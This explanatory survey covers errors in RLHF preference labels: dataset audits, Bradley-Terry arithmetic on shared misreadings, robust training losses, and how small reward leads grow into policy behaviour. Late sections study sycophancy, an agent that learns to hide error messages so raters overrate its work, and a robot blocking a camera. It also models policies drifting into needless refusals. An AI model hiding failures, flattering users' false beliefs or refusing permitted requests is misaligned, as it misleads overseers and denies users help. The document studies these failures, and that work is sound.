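This is good evidence that the rejected labels conflict with most of the dataset. It's weaker evidence that they are wrong, because a careful rater with an unusual view would also produce labels that conflict with the rest. The model could easily fit a misreading that most raters share, since many other labels would support it.

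Training loss can also be used to audit a dataset. Loss at step 600 separated the rejected labels from the others slightly better than the neighbor scores did, but a developer has to train the model first.

### Deleting or flipping

Song and colleagues then trained models from scratch on four versions of the data. The first column of results shows how often each model agreed with the original test labels. The second shows how often it agreed with Gemini's labels on only the 142 test comparisons where Gemini had reversed the original label.

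| Training data | Changes | All test labels | Reversed test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | None | 68.45% | 69.01% |
| Sanitized | 3,830 rejected labels deleted | 68.76% | 71.83% |
| Metric-only | 8,344 flagged labels deleted without arbitration | 68.79% | 72.54% |
| Repaired | 2,890 labels flipped, 974 deleted | 68.96% | 70.42% |

The gains are small, at most about 44 more correct answers out of 8,535 on the full test set and 5 more out of 142 on the reversed labels. A second run on the repaired data, with an earlier version of the training software, scored 68.55% on the full test set, so much of the difference on that set could be due to chance.

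A replication gives better evidence that the effect is real. The researchers continued training one partly trained model five times on the repaired data and five times on the uncleaned data. Every run on repaired data scored higher on the reversed labels than every run on uncleaned data, with an average difference of 3.6 points (p = 0.008). Across the whole test set, with Gemini's corrections, the gain was only 0.15 points, but a large gain would have been surprising because the repair changed just 2.4% of the training labels.

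Flipping labels worked here, unlike in most of Yeh and Li's tests, probably because Gemini had first judged the other response better. The researchers deleted both labels in a pair when Gemini judged both to be wrong. They exempted rare prompts from deletion, since a case with no close neighbors can look odd just because its nearest neighbors are about something else. The exemption didn't cover flipping, and they reversed the labels of 34 of these rare cases.

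Whether to flip or delete a label that looks like a misreading depends on the rater. If the rater skimmed past the message about the game, flipping the label probably gives the answer they would have chosen had they seen it. But flipping the label of a careful reader who objects to poisoning plots records a preference that this person rejects. Deleting that label loses their view but doesn't replace it with its opposite.

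### AI models checking people's labels

Song and colleagues used one language model to score the comparisons, another to decide which human labels were wrong, and language models again to test the result. They collected no new human labels. The tested models disagreed with the human label on about 37% of all test comparisons, but on 73% to 83% of those whose label Gemini had rejected and 87% to 95% of those whose label all three arbitrators had rejected.

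That could mean that the labels are wrong, or that language models share preferences or misread the same cases. The researchers concede that shared tendencies may explain part of the agreement. The models also disagreed with 53% to 61% of the flagged labels that Gemini had cleared. The flags evidently pick out labels that language models tend to disagree with, whether or not those labels are wrong.

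The gain on the reversed labels is partly circular, because Gemini corrected both the training data and those test labels. The original test labels are a fairer measure because they came from people, and the gains on them were small. On the corrected test set, the model trained on repaired data got 50 more comparisons right than the one trained on uncleaned data. Gemini hadn't rejected the labels of 48 of them, which counts against the gain being purely circular.

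### Giving human auditors more to work with

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used both human annotators and AI judges to curate a collection of 40 million comparisons. A language model first described each case, including what a user would want from a good answer and how to judge the responses. For a small set of comparisons, human annotators checked and edited these descriptions and decided the labels. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could consult AI models but not leave the decision to them. AI judges then labeled many more comparisons, using similar human-checked comparisons as examples.

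In an early round, filtering the data with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3 points. A separate experiment varied the resources available to the annotators.

| What annotators had | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| No new annotation | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the responses | 71.4 |
| Descriptions of the case as well | 72.1 |
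| Descriptions, search and other tools | 74.2 |

A second human review of the same screen helped very little, which suggests that many bad labels come from what raters don't know or can't check. However, the annotators labeled a different subset of the data under each condition, and differences between the subsets alone could shift the score by up to 0.6 points. Only the gain in the last row clearly exceeds that. The benchmarks also reward factual and mathematical accuracy, where a search engine helps most, so that gain may be weak evidence about misreadings of what a user wants.

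Liu and colleagues also put some of the discarded comparisons back with the winner and loser swapped, which improved the reward models at every stage. In these comparisons, as in Song's repaired data, a person or an AI judge had originally preferred the response now marked as the loser.

### What the rates count

The audits define an error in such different ways that their rates can't be averaged or ranked.

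| Audit | Labels examined | Rate | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Góral and colleagues | 50 mathematical questions | Over 40% | The chosen answer is inaccurate |
| Yeh and colleagues | 160 comparisons | About 25% | Three researchers outvote the label |
| Song and colleagues, training data | Flagged / random | 32.4% / 14.9% | Gemini finds the label objectively wrong |
| Song and colleagues, test data | Flagged / random | 31.5% / 18.4% | The same |
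| Song and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | 70 flagged / 70 random pairs | 25.7% / 5.7% | Similar answers get opposite scores, and Gemini finds at least one score unfair |
| Liu and colleagues | 40 million comparisons | 35% | The comparison didn't make it into the curated set |

These figures don't measure how often raters misread a case, because a label can also be wrong when the rater clicked the wrong button, misunderstood the instructions, or had to choose between two bad responses. The rater who preferred the test drive may have mistaken it for a warning, or may have clicked the wrong button. Some of the "errors" may also be disagreements. Gemini's instructions included putting harmlessness above helpfulness as an example guideline, and the faults it found included choosing preachy responses and unnecessary clarifying questions. Raters can reasonably disagree about both of these faults.

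The case in these audits most likely to be a misreading comes from HelpSteer2. One rater gave full marks to a list of articles about road-reporting systems, but Song and colleagues couldn't verify the articles. A similar answer with made-up statistics got 1 out of 4. The first rater probably believed the articles existed, though no one asked the rater to confirm this.

### An audit that records beliefs

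An audit would have to record what raters believed about each case to separate misreadings from other errors. Before looking at any labels, a few people would read each case in full and agree on the relevant facts, such as what the user wants and what each response says. Raters would then compare the responses on the usual screen and answer questions about those facts. The sample should include random cases as well as flagged ones, since a case may never be flagged if raters share the same misreading.

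Raters who got a fact wrong would see part of the conversation again and then choose again. A random half would see the passage they had missed, and the rest would see an irrelevant passage of similar length. The second group is necessary because people often change their answers anyway, as Ghafouri and colleagues found. If 60% switch after seeing the missed passage and 15% switch after seeing the irrelevant one, the false belief accounted for about 45 percentage points of the switching.

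| Belief about the case | Choice after seeing the missed passage | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Not needed | Genuine disagreement, if the label differs from others |
| Wrong | Changes | The misreading probably decided the label |
| Wrong | Stays the same | The misreading made no difference |

An arbitrator like Gemini could judge the same labels, which would show how many of the labels it marks as errors are misreadings and how many reflect values that differ from the model's. The raters of old datasets can't be reached. New raters could show which cases people tend to misread, but not whether a particular label came from a misreading.

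The closest existing work is on a different task. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel and colleagues, 2024), annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and explained each label. In a second round, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, supported its label. A label counted as an error if its annotator rejected all of their own explanations for it, and as a legitimate difference if they accepted at least one. *EVADE* (2025) has language models write and check the explanations instead.

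A second round lets raters correct themselves, which suits cases where no outsider has the authority to overrule them. But a rater who still misreads the sentence will approve the same bad explanation again, because nobody checks whether they have the facts right.

No published audit of preference labels seems to record raters' beliefs in this way. Liu and colleagues came fairly close by having annotators check descriptions of what a user would want. But a language model wrote the first drafts, so the descriptions don't show what a rater would have believed without help. OpenAI may already have better material in the summaries its contractors write before rating.

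## What a reward model learns from misread labels

A reward model can still rank responses correctly after training on many scattered labeling errors, but a few errors concentrated on one kind of case can reverse its ranking there. Misreadings that raters share can be concentrated in this way, and an audit that looks for labels that clash with similar ones leaves most of them in place. The slight improvement from training on repaired labels therefore doesn't show that misread labels do little harm.

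### Misreadings in the Bradley-Terry formula

Suppose raters who understand a case prefer response A with probability $p$. A share $m$ of raters misread the case in a way that reverses their judgment, so they prefer A with probability $1-p$. The probability that a label favors A is then

$$q = (1-m)\,p + m\,(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 0.9 and $m$ is 0.1, $q$ is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Bradley-Terry converts a probability into a difference in reward by taking $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, so the reward gap falls from 2.20 to 1.52. A still gets the higher reward. The formula can also be written as

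$$q - \tfrac12 = (1-2m)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

so under these assumptions the ranking reverses only if more than half of the raters misread the case.

Misread labels shrink large reward gaps the most. If 99% of raters who understood the case would prefer response A to response B, the gap should be 4.60, but a 10% misreading rate reduces it to 2.11. The gap can't exceed 2.20 at that rate, however bad B is, because at least a tenth of the labels will favor B. The reward model therefore scores a terrible response only moderately below a good one.

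Now suppose that 5% of the dataset consists of long chats about video games, that 60% of raters miss the setting in these chats, and that nobody misreads anything else. With $p$ at 0.9 again, the probability for the game chats is

$$q = 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.42$$

The gap is now −0.32, so the refusal gets the higher reward, even though only 3% of all judgments (60% of 5%) were misreadings. If these misreadings had been spread evenly over the dataset, $q$ would be 0.876 everywhere and the gap would be 1.96.

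A developer would have trouble noticing this from the reward model's test accuracy. If the test labels come from similar raters, 58% of the labels for game chats also favor the refusal. A reward model that prefers the refusal therefore scores 16 points higher on these chats than one that prefers A, and 0.8 points higher on the whole test.

The 50% threshold holds only if misreaders prefer the wrong answer as consistently as other raters prefer the right one, and misreaders may well be more consistent. For example, perhaps only 70% of raters who know about the game prefer A, because some dislike violent games, while 95% of those who believe the murder plot is real prefer the refusal. The ranking then reverses once about 31% of raters misread the case.

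The calculation also assumes that the reward model can distinguish game chats from other chats. If it can't, it will score game chats much like requests for help with real poisonings, where the refusal should score higher. It could then get the game chats wrong even if raters had labeled most of them correctly.

### What more labels can fix

With more labels, the observed share of votes for A converges to $q$. Whether this helps depends on which side of one half $q$ falls on. The table shows how often a majority of raters would choose A in the two examples.

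| Raters | 10% misread the case ($q$ = 0.82) | 60% misread the case ($q$ = 0.42) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 42% |
| 5 | 96% | 35% |
| 101 | Nearly 100% | 5% |

The raters in the last column don't influence one another, but their errors add up because the same long chat misleads most of them in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes this point about stress and tiredness, which could shift many raters' judgments the same way. Averaging may not remove such a shift even if raters are independent, and if they also influence one another, each additional label adds less information. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test and doesn't measure the effect.

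Even in the first column, more labels restore only the ranking. The gap stays at 1.52 however many raters there are.

There is good evidence that reward models can learn from labels with many independent errors. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller ones on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. In one version, they drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and 33.6% differed from the noiseless labels. The quality of the responses the smaller models selected still rose with the number of comparisons roughly as predicted, though the fit was slightly worse.

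The proof for noisy labels scores each response by the share of its comparisons that it wins. With enough comparisons, luck has little effect on that share. But the proof assumes that labels are independent once the true rewards are fixed, and that the better response is always more likely to win. If most raters misread the game, the expected share is itself wrong.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, separate these two sources of error for labels made by an AI rater. If a model trains only on $N$ such labels, the expected squared error of one training step is

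$$B^2 + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}$$

where $B$ is the difference between what the AI labels and human labels would teach on average, and $\sigma_f^2$ measures how much the AI labels' effect varies from case to case. More AI labels reduce the second term but leave $B$ unchanged. The method therefore mixes in a small set of trusted human labels, and gives them more weight when the AI rater seems more biased. That could correct an AI rater that overlooks games, provided the people who labeled the trusted set noticed them. If they made the same mistake, $B$ would be close to zero and the method would see little to correct.

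### Hidden context and an accidental election

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't part of the reward model's input. What a rater believed about a case is one example. The paper's other examples include who the rater is and whether raters understood the instructions differently. The reward model has to give each response one score, so it has to combine the different contexts.

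They prove that Bradley-Terry training does this with a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other responses, and the learned rewards rank responses in the same order as their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

Under this rule, a minority of raters who misread a case can reverse a ranking. Suppose the question about the king has a third response, C, which refuses and also accuses the user of plotting a murder. The 60% of raters who know about the game prefer A (the answer) to B (the polite refusal), and B to C. The other 40% think the user is plotting a murder, so they prefer B to C and C to A.

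| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: answers the question | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: refuses politely | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C: refuses and accuses the user | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer A to B, but B gets the highest reward because everyone prefers B to C. In this example, B gets a higher reward than A if more than a third of raters misread the case. If the developer had never included responses like C, more than half of raters would have to misread it for B to get the higher reward.

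Siththaranjan and colleagues worry more that the rule ignores how much people care. In their example, most users of a college-advice chatbot come from well-off families and would slightly rather not hear about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. Training on their preferences makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which greatly harms the few users who need them. Averaging everyone's utility would protect that minority, but it wouldn't do much about misreadings, because a rater who thinks A helps a murderer would presumably give it an extremely low score.

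They also prove that hidden context doesn't distort the ranking if its effects are independent and identically distributed across responses, except with some unusual distributions. Misreading the game doesn't meet this condition, because it lowers the value of every helpful answer and raises the value of every refusal.

Another of their theorems shows that even unlimited comparisons are not, in general, enough to recover the average utility of each response. The game chats have a similar problem. If 42% of labels favor A, perhaps 60% of raters missed the game, or perhaps everyone noticed it and 58% dislike such answers. A reward model trained on the labels alone will be the same in both cases.

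Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels alone, 77% for the harmlessness labels alone, and 53% for both together. So the method could detect that information was missing from the data.

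It would probably also detect that raters are divided over the game chats, but it wouldn't show why, and it wouldn't detect a misreading that nearly all raters share. The researchers suggest penalizing responses with uncertain scores. In one version, this reduced how often the reward model preferred harmful answers on trick prompts from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. On the game chats, however, the penalty would lower the score of A, the response that divides raters most, and so would favor refusing.

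### Swapping labels on purpose

*Aligning to Illusions* measured the effect of wrong labels by adding them to HH-RLHF. It swapped the winner and loser in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training comparisons, chosen at random, and trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion) reward models on the results. All of the models judged the same 8,552 test comparisons, whose labels were unchanged.

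For DeBERTa, the average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped, and for Gemma it halved at 32.6%. This roughly matches the formula, which predicts that the gap will halve at 25% for nearly even pairs and at about 19% for pairs with $p = 0.9$.

Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20%, 4.5 with 30%, and 17.4 with 50%, where the labels contain no information. The paper warns that accuracy, the usual test, hides the damage. That's partly fair, but accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, and random swaps below 50% shouldn't change that on average. A smaller gap between the two responses' scores may also do little harm by itself, since halving every reward leaves the ranking unchanged.

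The DeBERTa models trained with 10% of labels swapped were only 0.9 points less accurate than the clean models, but they ranked 11% of test pairs differently, which is a better sign of damage. Nearly as many pairs must have changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Some of these changes could be ordinary variation between training runs. With more swaps, the rewards also depended more on response length.

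#### Close pairs

The paper also swapped 30% of the labels selectively. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest reward gaps left the signal mostly intact, while swapping them on the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. DeBERTa then ranked 40% of test pairs differently, compared with 20% when the same share of labels was swapped at random.

The paper's explanation is that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. This is plausible when the labels are correct, but a swapped label on a clear pair should change the model especially strongly, because the model confidently ranks that pair the other way. The result needs a better explanation, but it does show that the same number of wrong labels can have very different effects depending on which pairs are mislabeled.

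#### Choosing the best of 64

To test whether worse rewards lead to worse responses, the paper used best-of-N selection on 64 generated responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model picked the response it scored highest among the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64, and the clean reward model then scored the picks.

Picking with the clean reward model raised the score by 0.335. The gain shrank as more labels were swapped, and with 50% swapped it was about zero, no better than picking at random. Every reward model still gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

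This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because a model trained on labels that are right half the time has nothing to learn and could hardly do better than chance. The clean model was also judging its own picks, which gave it an advantage. It was trained on the unmodified HH-RLHF labels, so any misreading shared by that dataset's raters counts as correct throughout the experiment. The paper didn't train a policy on these rewards. Its estimate that 10–15% of the original labels were already wrong rests on the 63% agreement rate, which can't support such a narrow range.

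Systematic errors in real datasets can go unnoticed for a long time. The paper describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with AI ratings. The bug affected so many scores that correcting them changed the winner in nearly half of all examples. People found it only by reading the data, months after the dataset's release.

### Labels that reward models resist

A reward model doesn't learn every label it trains on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) compared two public reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. One was trained on the same data as the other, plus HH-RLHF. Adding HH-RLHF raised agreement with that dataset's labels from 57% to 74%. The model trained on HH-RLHF therefore preferred the response that raters had rejected in 26% of the HH-RLHF comparisons it had trained on.

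Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo mark whether each response was helpful and whether it was harmless, and derived a preference from these marks. The last column of the table shows how often that preference matched the human label.

| Reward model's ranking | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the label before and after training | 48% | 86% |
| Matched only after training | 26% | 74% |
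| Matched only before training | 8% | 47% |
| Never matched | 18% | 34% |

The reward model thus tended to resist labels that GPT-4 Turbo also disagreed with. This is good if the labels are wrong, as many of them may be. If one rater misses the game but most raters of similar chats notice it, the reward model can learn from the others and ignore the mistake.

GPT-4 Turbo detected no difference between the responses in 73% of all pairs, so the agreement rates must describe only the other 27%. The researchers read the responses themselves and confirmed that the two were often indistinguishable. A reward model could easily fail to match the labels on such pairs even if nobody made a mistake. The two models may also share preferences that the human raters didn't have.

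Training made things worse on 8% of pairs, which shows that other labels can override a label even when the reward model initially agreed with it. The overridden label may be a misreading or correct.

### Errors that depend on the case

Random swaps imitate misreadings poorly because people misread some cases more often than others. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested errors that depend on features of the case. Simulated robots learned to walk or run from comparisons between recordings of their movements. The researchers flipped 10–40% of the labels, either at random or in eight other ways, such as on pairs of recordings that looked alike or pairs whose predicted rewards were close. They trained the robots with RIME, a method that filters out labels that differ too much from the reward model's predictions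 and flips some of them.

With 10% of labels flipped, the robots did worse under feature-dependent errors than under random ones in 20 of 24 comparisons. At 20%, they did so in only 11 of 24, and the results varied a lot between runs. Errors that depend on the case therefore often harm this method more than random ones, but not always.

Like audits that rely on a reward model's predictions, RIME may reject the correct labels if most raters misread a kind of case. In the main comparison of methods, which used a simulated running robot, RIME came first in only 6% of settings, even though the other methods made no explicit attempt to remove errors.

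The experiments also complicate the finding about close pairs in *Aligning to Illusions*. In the walking task, errors on recordings with similar raw measurements tended to be fairly harmless. With 40% of labels flipped, the robot's average score was 360, compared with 120 under random errors. The researchers point out that similar recordings usually have similar true rewards, so confusing them does little harm. Errors on pairs that the reward model itself scored as close were much worse for the running robot (182 against 473 with 30% flipped), though not for the walking one. A reward model may score two responses as close only because it hasn't learned what separates them, and wrong labels can then prevent it from learning the difference.

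AI raters in the study made mostly harmless errors on one easy task, balancing a pole. A small vision model got 46% of comparisons wrong, largely between similar images, yet the system learned far more from its labels than from labels with the same number of random errors. A larger model got only 7% wrong, but in a single run the system did worse with its labels than with random errors at the same rate. These mild errors are also unlike a misreading of the medieval chat, where one response is much better than the other once a rater knows about the game.

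### Can training correct the errors?

*Aligning to Illusions* cites a study in which reward models seemed robust until 30–40% of labels had been flipped at random, and the experiment by Aouad and colleagues also suggests that reward models tolerate noise. But this tolerance may not carry over to the trained policy. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, cite a finding that raising the share of flipped labels by 10% can reduce a policy's win rate by 30%. Tolerance of random flips is also mostly irrelevant to the game chats, where the wrong answer has a majority.

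Another reply is that a better loss function can correct the errors. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed one. If each label is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, the corrected loss, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

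Here $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ is the DPO loss for the stored label, and $\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$ is the loss with the winner and loser swapped. The subtraction removes the expected contribution of the flipped labels, so the result, averaged over all possible flips, equals the ordinary loss on correct labels.

Even when the correction works, training on flipped labels takes more data. Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the remaining error is proportional to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of labels flipped, and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. With 40% of labels flipped, the bound is five times as large as with none, so matching the original bound takes 25 times as many labels. At 50%, the labels carry no information and the corrected loss is undefined.

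The more serious limitation is that $\varepsilon$ has to be the same for every case. In terms of probabilities, the loss replaces the observed $q$ with

$$\hat p = \frac{q - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

In the example where 10% of raters misread every case, the correction gives (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.9, which is the right answer. For the dataset where all the misreadings are in the game chats, suppose the developer knows that 3% of all judgments are misreadings and sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.03. The corrected probability for the game chats falls from 0.42 to 0.415, which makes the wrong preference slightly stronger. For the rest of the data, which had no errors, it rises from 0.90 to 0.926, which exaggerates the correct preferences.

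A higher setting would make this worse. The guide recommends values between 0.05 and 0.2, and at 0.2 the probability for the game chats falls to 0.37.

Researchers often make the same assumption, that errors are random, when they design tests. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) attributes one type of error to fatigue, misunderstanding or inattention. It simulates this error by replacing the label with a random point on the rating scale, but a person who misunderstands the medieval chat doesn't choose at random.

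#### A different error rate for each case

Xu and colleagues let the flip rate vary from case to case. Their loss uses the formula for $q$ from the start of this section, with a separate $\varepsilon$ for each comparison in place of $m$. A small model estimates that rate from the lengths of the responses, the predictability of their text, and the gap between their rewards. If the estimate is above one half, training can push towards the response the label rejected.

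They tested this on UltraFeedback with a small language model. They flipped the labels to which a simulated error model gave the highest flip probabilities. The table shows each method's accuracy on test labels without added flips.

| Training labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO, one rate | Xu's method, varying rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
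| 30% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

The loss with one rate helped somewhat at first but did worse than ordinary DPO when 40% of labels were flipped. Xu's method did well throughout, but the simulated errors followed simple features of the text, and the method searched for patterns in the same kind of features. Raters may miss more in long chats, so conversation length could help identify misread labels, but the method measures only the lengths of the responses. Its features also wouldn't show that an early message mentions a video game.

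The method also has to estimate both the flip rate and the true preference from the same labels. Its proof that training finds the right flip rates assumes that the policy already predicts the true preferences, and its proof that the policy learns those preferences assumes that the flip rates are right. In practice, the researchers first train the flip model using what the language model has learned early in training, before it can fit many of the errors. That could work if the early model handles game chats correctly. If it doesn't, the method can't distinguish a true preference of 0.9 with 60% of labels flipped from a true preference of 0.42 with none flipped, since both predict the same labels.

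Comprehension checks could estimate the missing number, the share of raters who missed the game. If they showed that 60% had missed it, putting 0.6 into the formula for $\hat p$ would recover 0.9. But the estimate would have to be very accurate. An estimate of 65% would give 0.77, and one of 55% would give 1.3, which is impossible for a probability. It would be safer to have the raters who missed the game choose again.

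## How misread labels reach a model's behaviour and values

In the example where 60% of raters missed the video game, 58% of the labels for those chats favoured the refusal, so its reward was 0.32 points higher than the answer's. A policy trained on that reward may end up refusing almost every time, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, even when the lead is small. It doesn't match the proportions in which raters voted.

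### How a small lead grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a behaviour more common. They start from the known form of the best policy under the usual penalty for straying from the starting model:

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)}}{Z_k(x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward, and $k$ is how strongly training pushes towards high reward (a weaker penalty means a larger $k$). $Z_k$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

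Suppose the starting model refuses the question about the king 20% of the time, and every refusal scores 0.32 points above every answer. Training then multiplies the odds of a refusal by $e^{0.32k}$.

| Strength of training ($k$) | Share of responses that refuse |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 20 | 99% |

The same arithmetic can also help the user. When only 10% of raters misread every case, response A kept a lead of 1.52 points, and at $k = 5$ that lead would cut refusals from 20% to about one in 8,000. Misreading may therefore do the policy little harm if it only shrinks the correct response's lead, but it can do a lot of harm if it reverses a narrow one.

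The result also depends on the starting model. If it refuses this question once in 1,000 tries, training at $k = 10$ raises its refusal rate to only 2.5%, because there are so few refusals to reinforce.

In general, let $g$ be 1 if a response shows the behaviour in question and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes the behaviour's frequency by

$$\frac{\text{Cov}\big(g,\ e^{k r}\big)}{Z_k}$$

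where the covariance is over the starting model's responses. When training is weak, this comes down to whether responses with the behaviour have a higher average reward than the others. When training is strong, the highest scores count for much more than the average. Suppose every answer scores 0.1, while 99% of refusals score 0 and 1% score 2, perhaps because they are unusually kind. Refusals then have the lower average, and at $k = 1$ they become slightly rarer. At $k = 5$ they make up 97% of responses, nearly all of them the unusually kind sort. A developer who compared only average rewards would have predicted the opposite.

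### Agreeing with the user's mistakes

Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed. They trace it to comparisons between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response, then average over pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' choices exactly, the learned reward favours agreement on average whenever the result is positive.

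Agreement can win most comparisons even when its average log-odds of being preferred are negative. If 60% of raters prefer agreement in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, the average is slightly negative, because raters' strong dislike of the flattery in the tenth pair outweighs their mild preference for agreement in the other nine.

The researchers tested how often public reward models favour responses that agree with a mistaken user. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess, or had the user challenge a first answer. For each prompt, they generated and scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. With best-of-N selection, larger samples increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

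That is good evidence for the step from reward to behaviour but weaker evidence for the step from raters to reward, because the experiment scored responses with reward models that were already trained and didn't examine the people who had supplied the labels.

It is also unclear how much of this sycophancy comes from misreadings. The paper gives two reasons raters might favor agreement. A rater may like a supportive tone while knowing that the user is wrong, which is a matter of taste. Or the rater may share the user's mistake and so wrongly believe that the agreeing response is accurate. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. If they are right, developers face a trade-off, because the prompt's author is also the person least likely to misread what it asks for.

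*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that training could amplify the biases of stressed or tired raters in the same way.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from making sycophancy worse. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. In the simple king example, an equivalent penalty of 0.32 points on refusals would keep the refusal rate at the starting model's 20%. But the developer would need a reliable way to detect game chats where refusing is wrong, which they could instead use to correct the labels directly. The researchers haven't tested their version, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

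### Raters who see only part of what happened

Sometimes the policy can influence what the rater believes, as when the robot hand learned to block the camera's view of the object. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this situation mathematically. In its model, the rater sees only a partial record of what an AI agent did, forms a belief about what probably happened, and prefers the record whose outcome they expect to be better on average.

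Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a course of events $s$, and $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ the value that the rater would expect after seeing its record. Ordinary reward learning recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$, so training favors whatever looks best. The rater can be wrong in two directions:

$$E^+ = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\ G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

$E^+$ is the overestimation error and $E^-$ is the underestimation error. Each can lead to a kind of bad policy. *Deceptive inflation* occurs when a policy looks better than the truly best one by making the rater overestimate more. *Overjustification* occurs when a policy makes the rater underestimate less than the best one does, but gives up real value to do so, like a student who spends an entire meeting proving that last week's work got done.

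Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the policy that looks best must show at least one of these failures. They assume that the same events always leave the same record. For any policy, apparent value minus true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best one, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have higher average overestimation, lower average underestimation, or both.

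In one of their examples, an agent installs software and a rater reads the log. The agent earns 1 point for installing some drivers. It can then stop, or try to install a second package, which earns 10 more points if it works and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also add a command that discards error messages, but it loses 1 more point if it hides a failure this way. Successes always appear in the log, but if the log shows nothing after the drivers, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure.

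Suppose the second package installs successfully half the time, and a rater who sees a quiet log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. A hidden failure gives a total of −5 and stopping gives 1, so the rater values a quiet log at −2. The last two columns of the table show a harder installation, which works only 10% of the time, with a rater who is 90% sure that a quiet log means a hidden failure.

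| What the agent does after the drivers | True value (50% success) | Apparent value | True value (10% success) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the easier case, the agent should log honestly, but hiding errors looks better to the rater, so training produces deceptive inflation. In the harder case, the agent should stop, but stopping looks terrible to such a suspicious rater. Training therefore favors overjustification, in which the agent attempts a hopeless installation with full logs just to show that it is hiding nothing. Lang and colleagues simulated both cases, and training produced the policies that the theory predicts.

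The rater in the first case isn't careless or gullible, since to prefer honest logging they would have to believe that more than five-sixths of quiet logs hide a failure. The gap between apparent and true value would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge. Real raters might partly catch on as hidden failures become more common, which would make the problem milder than in the example.

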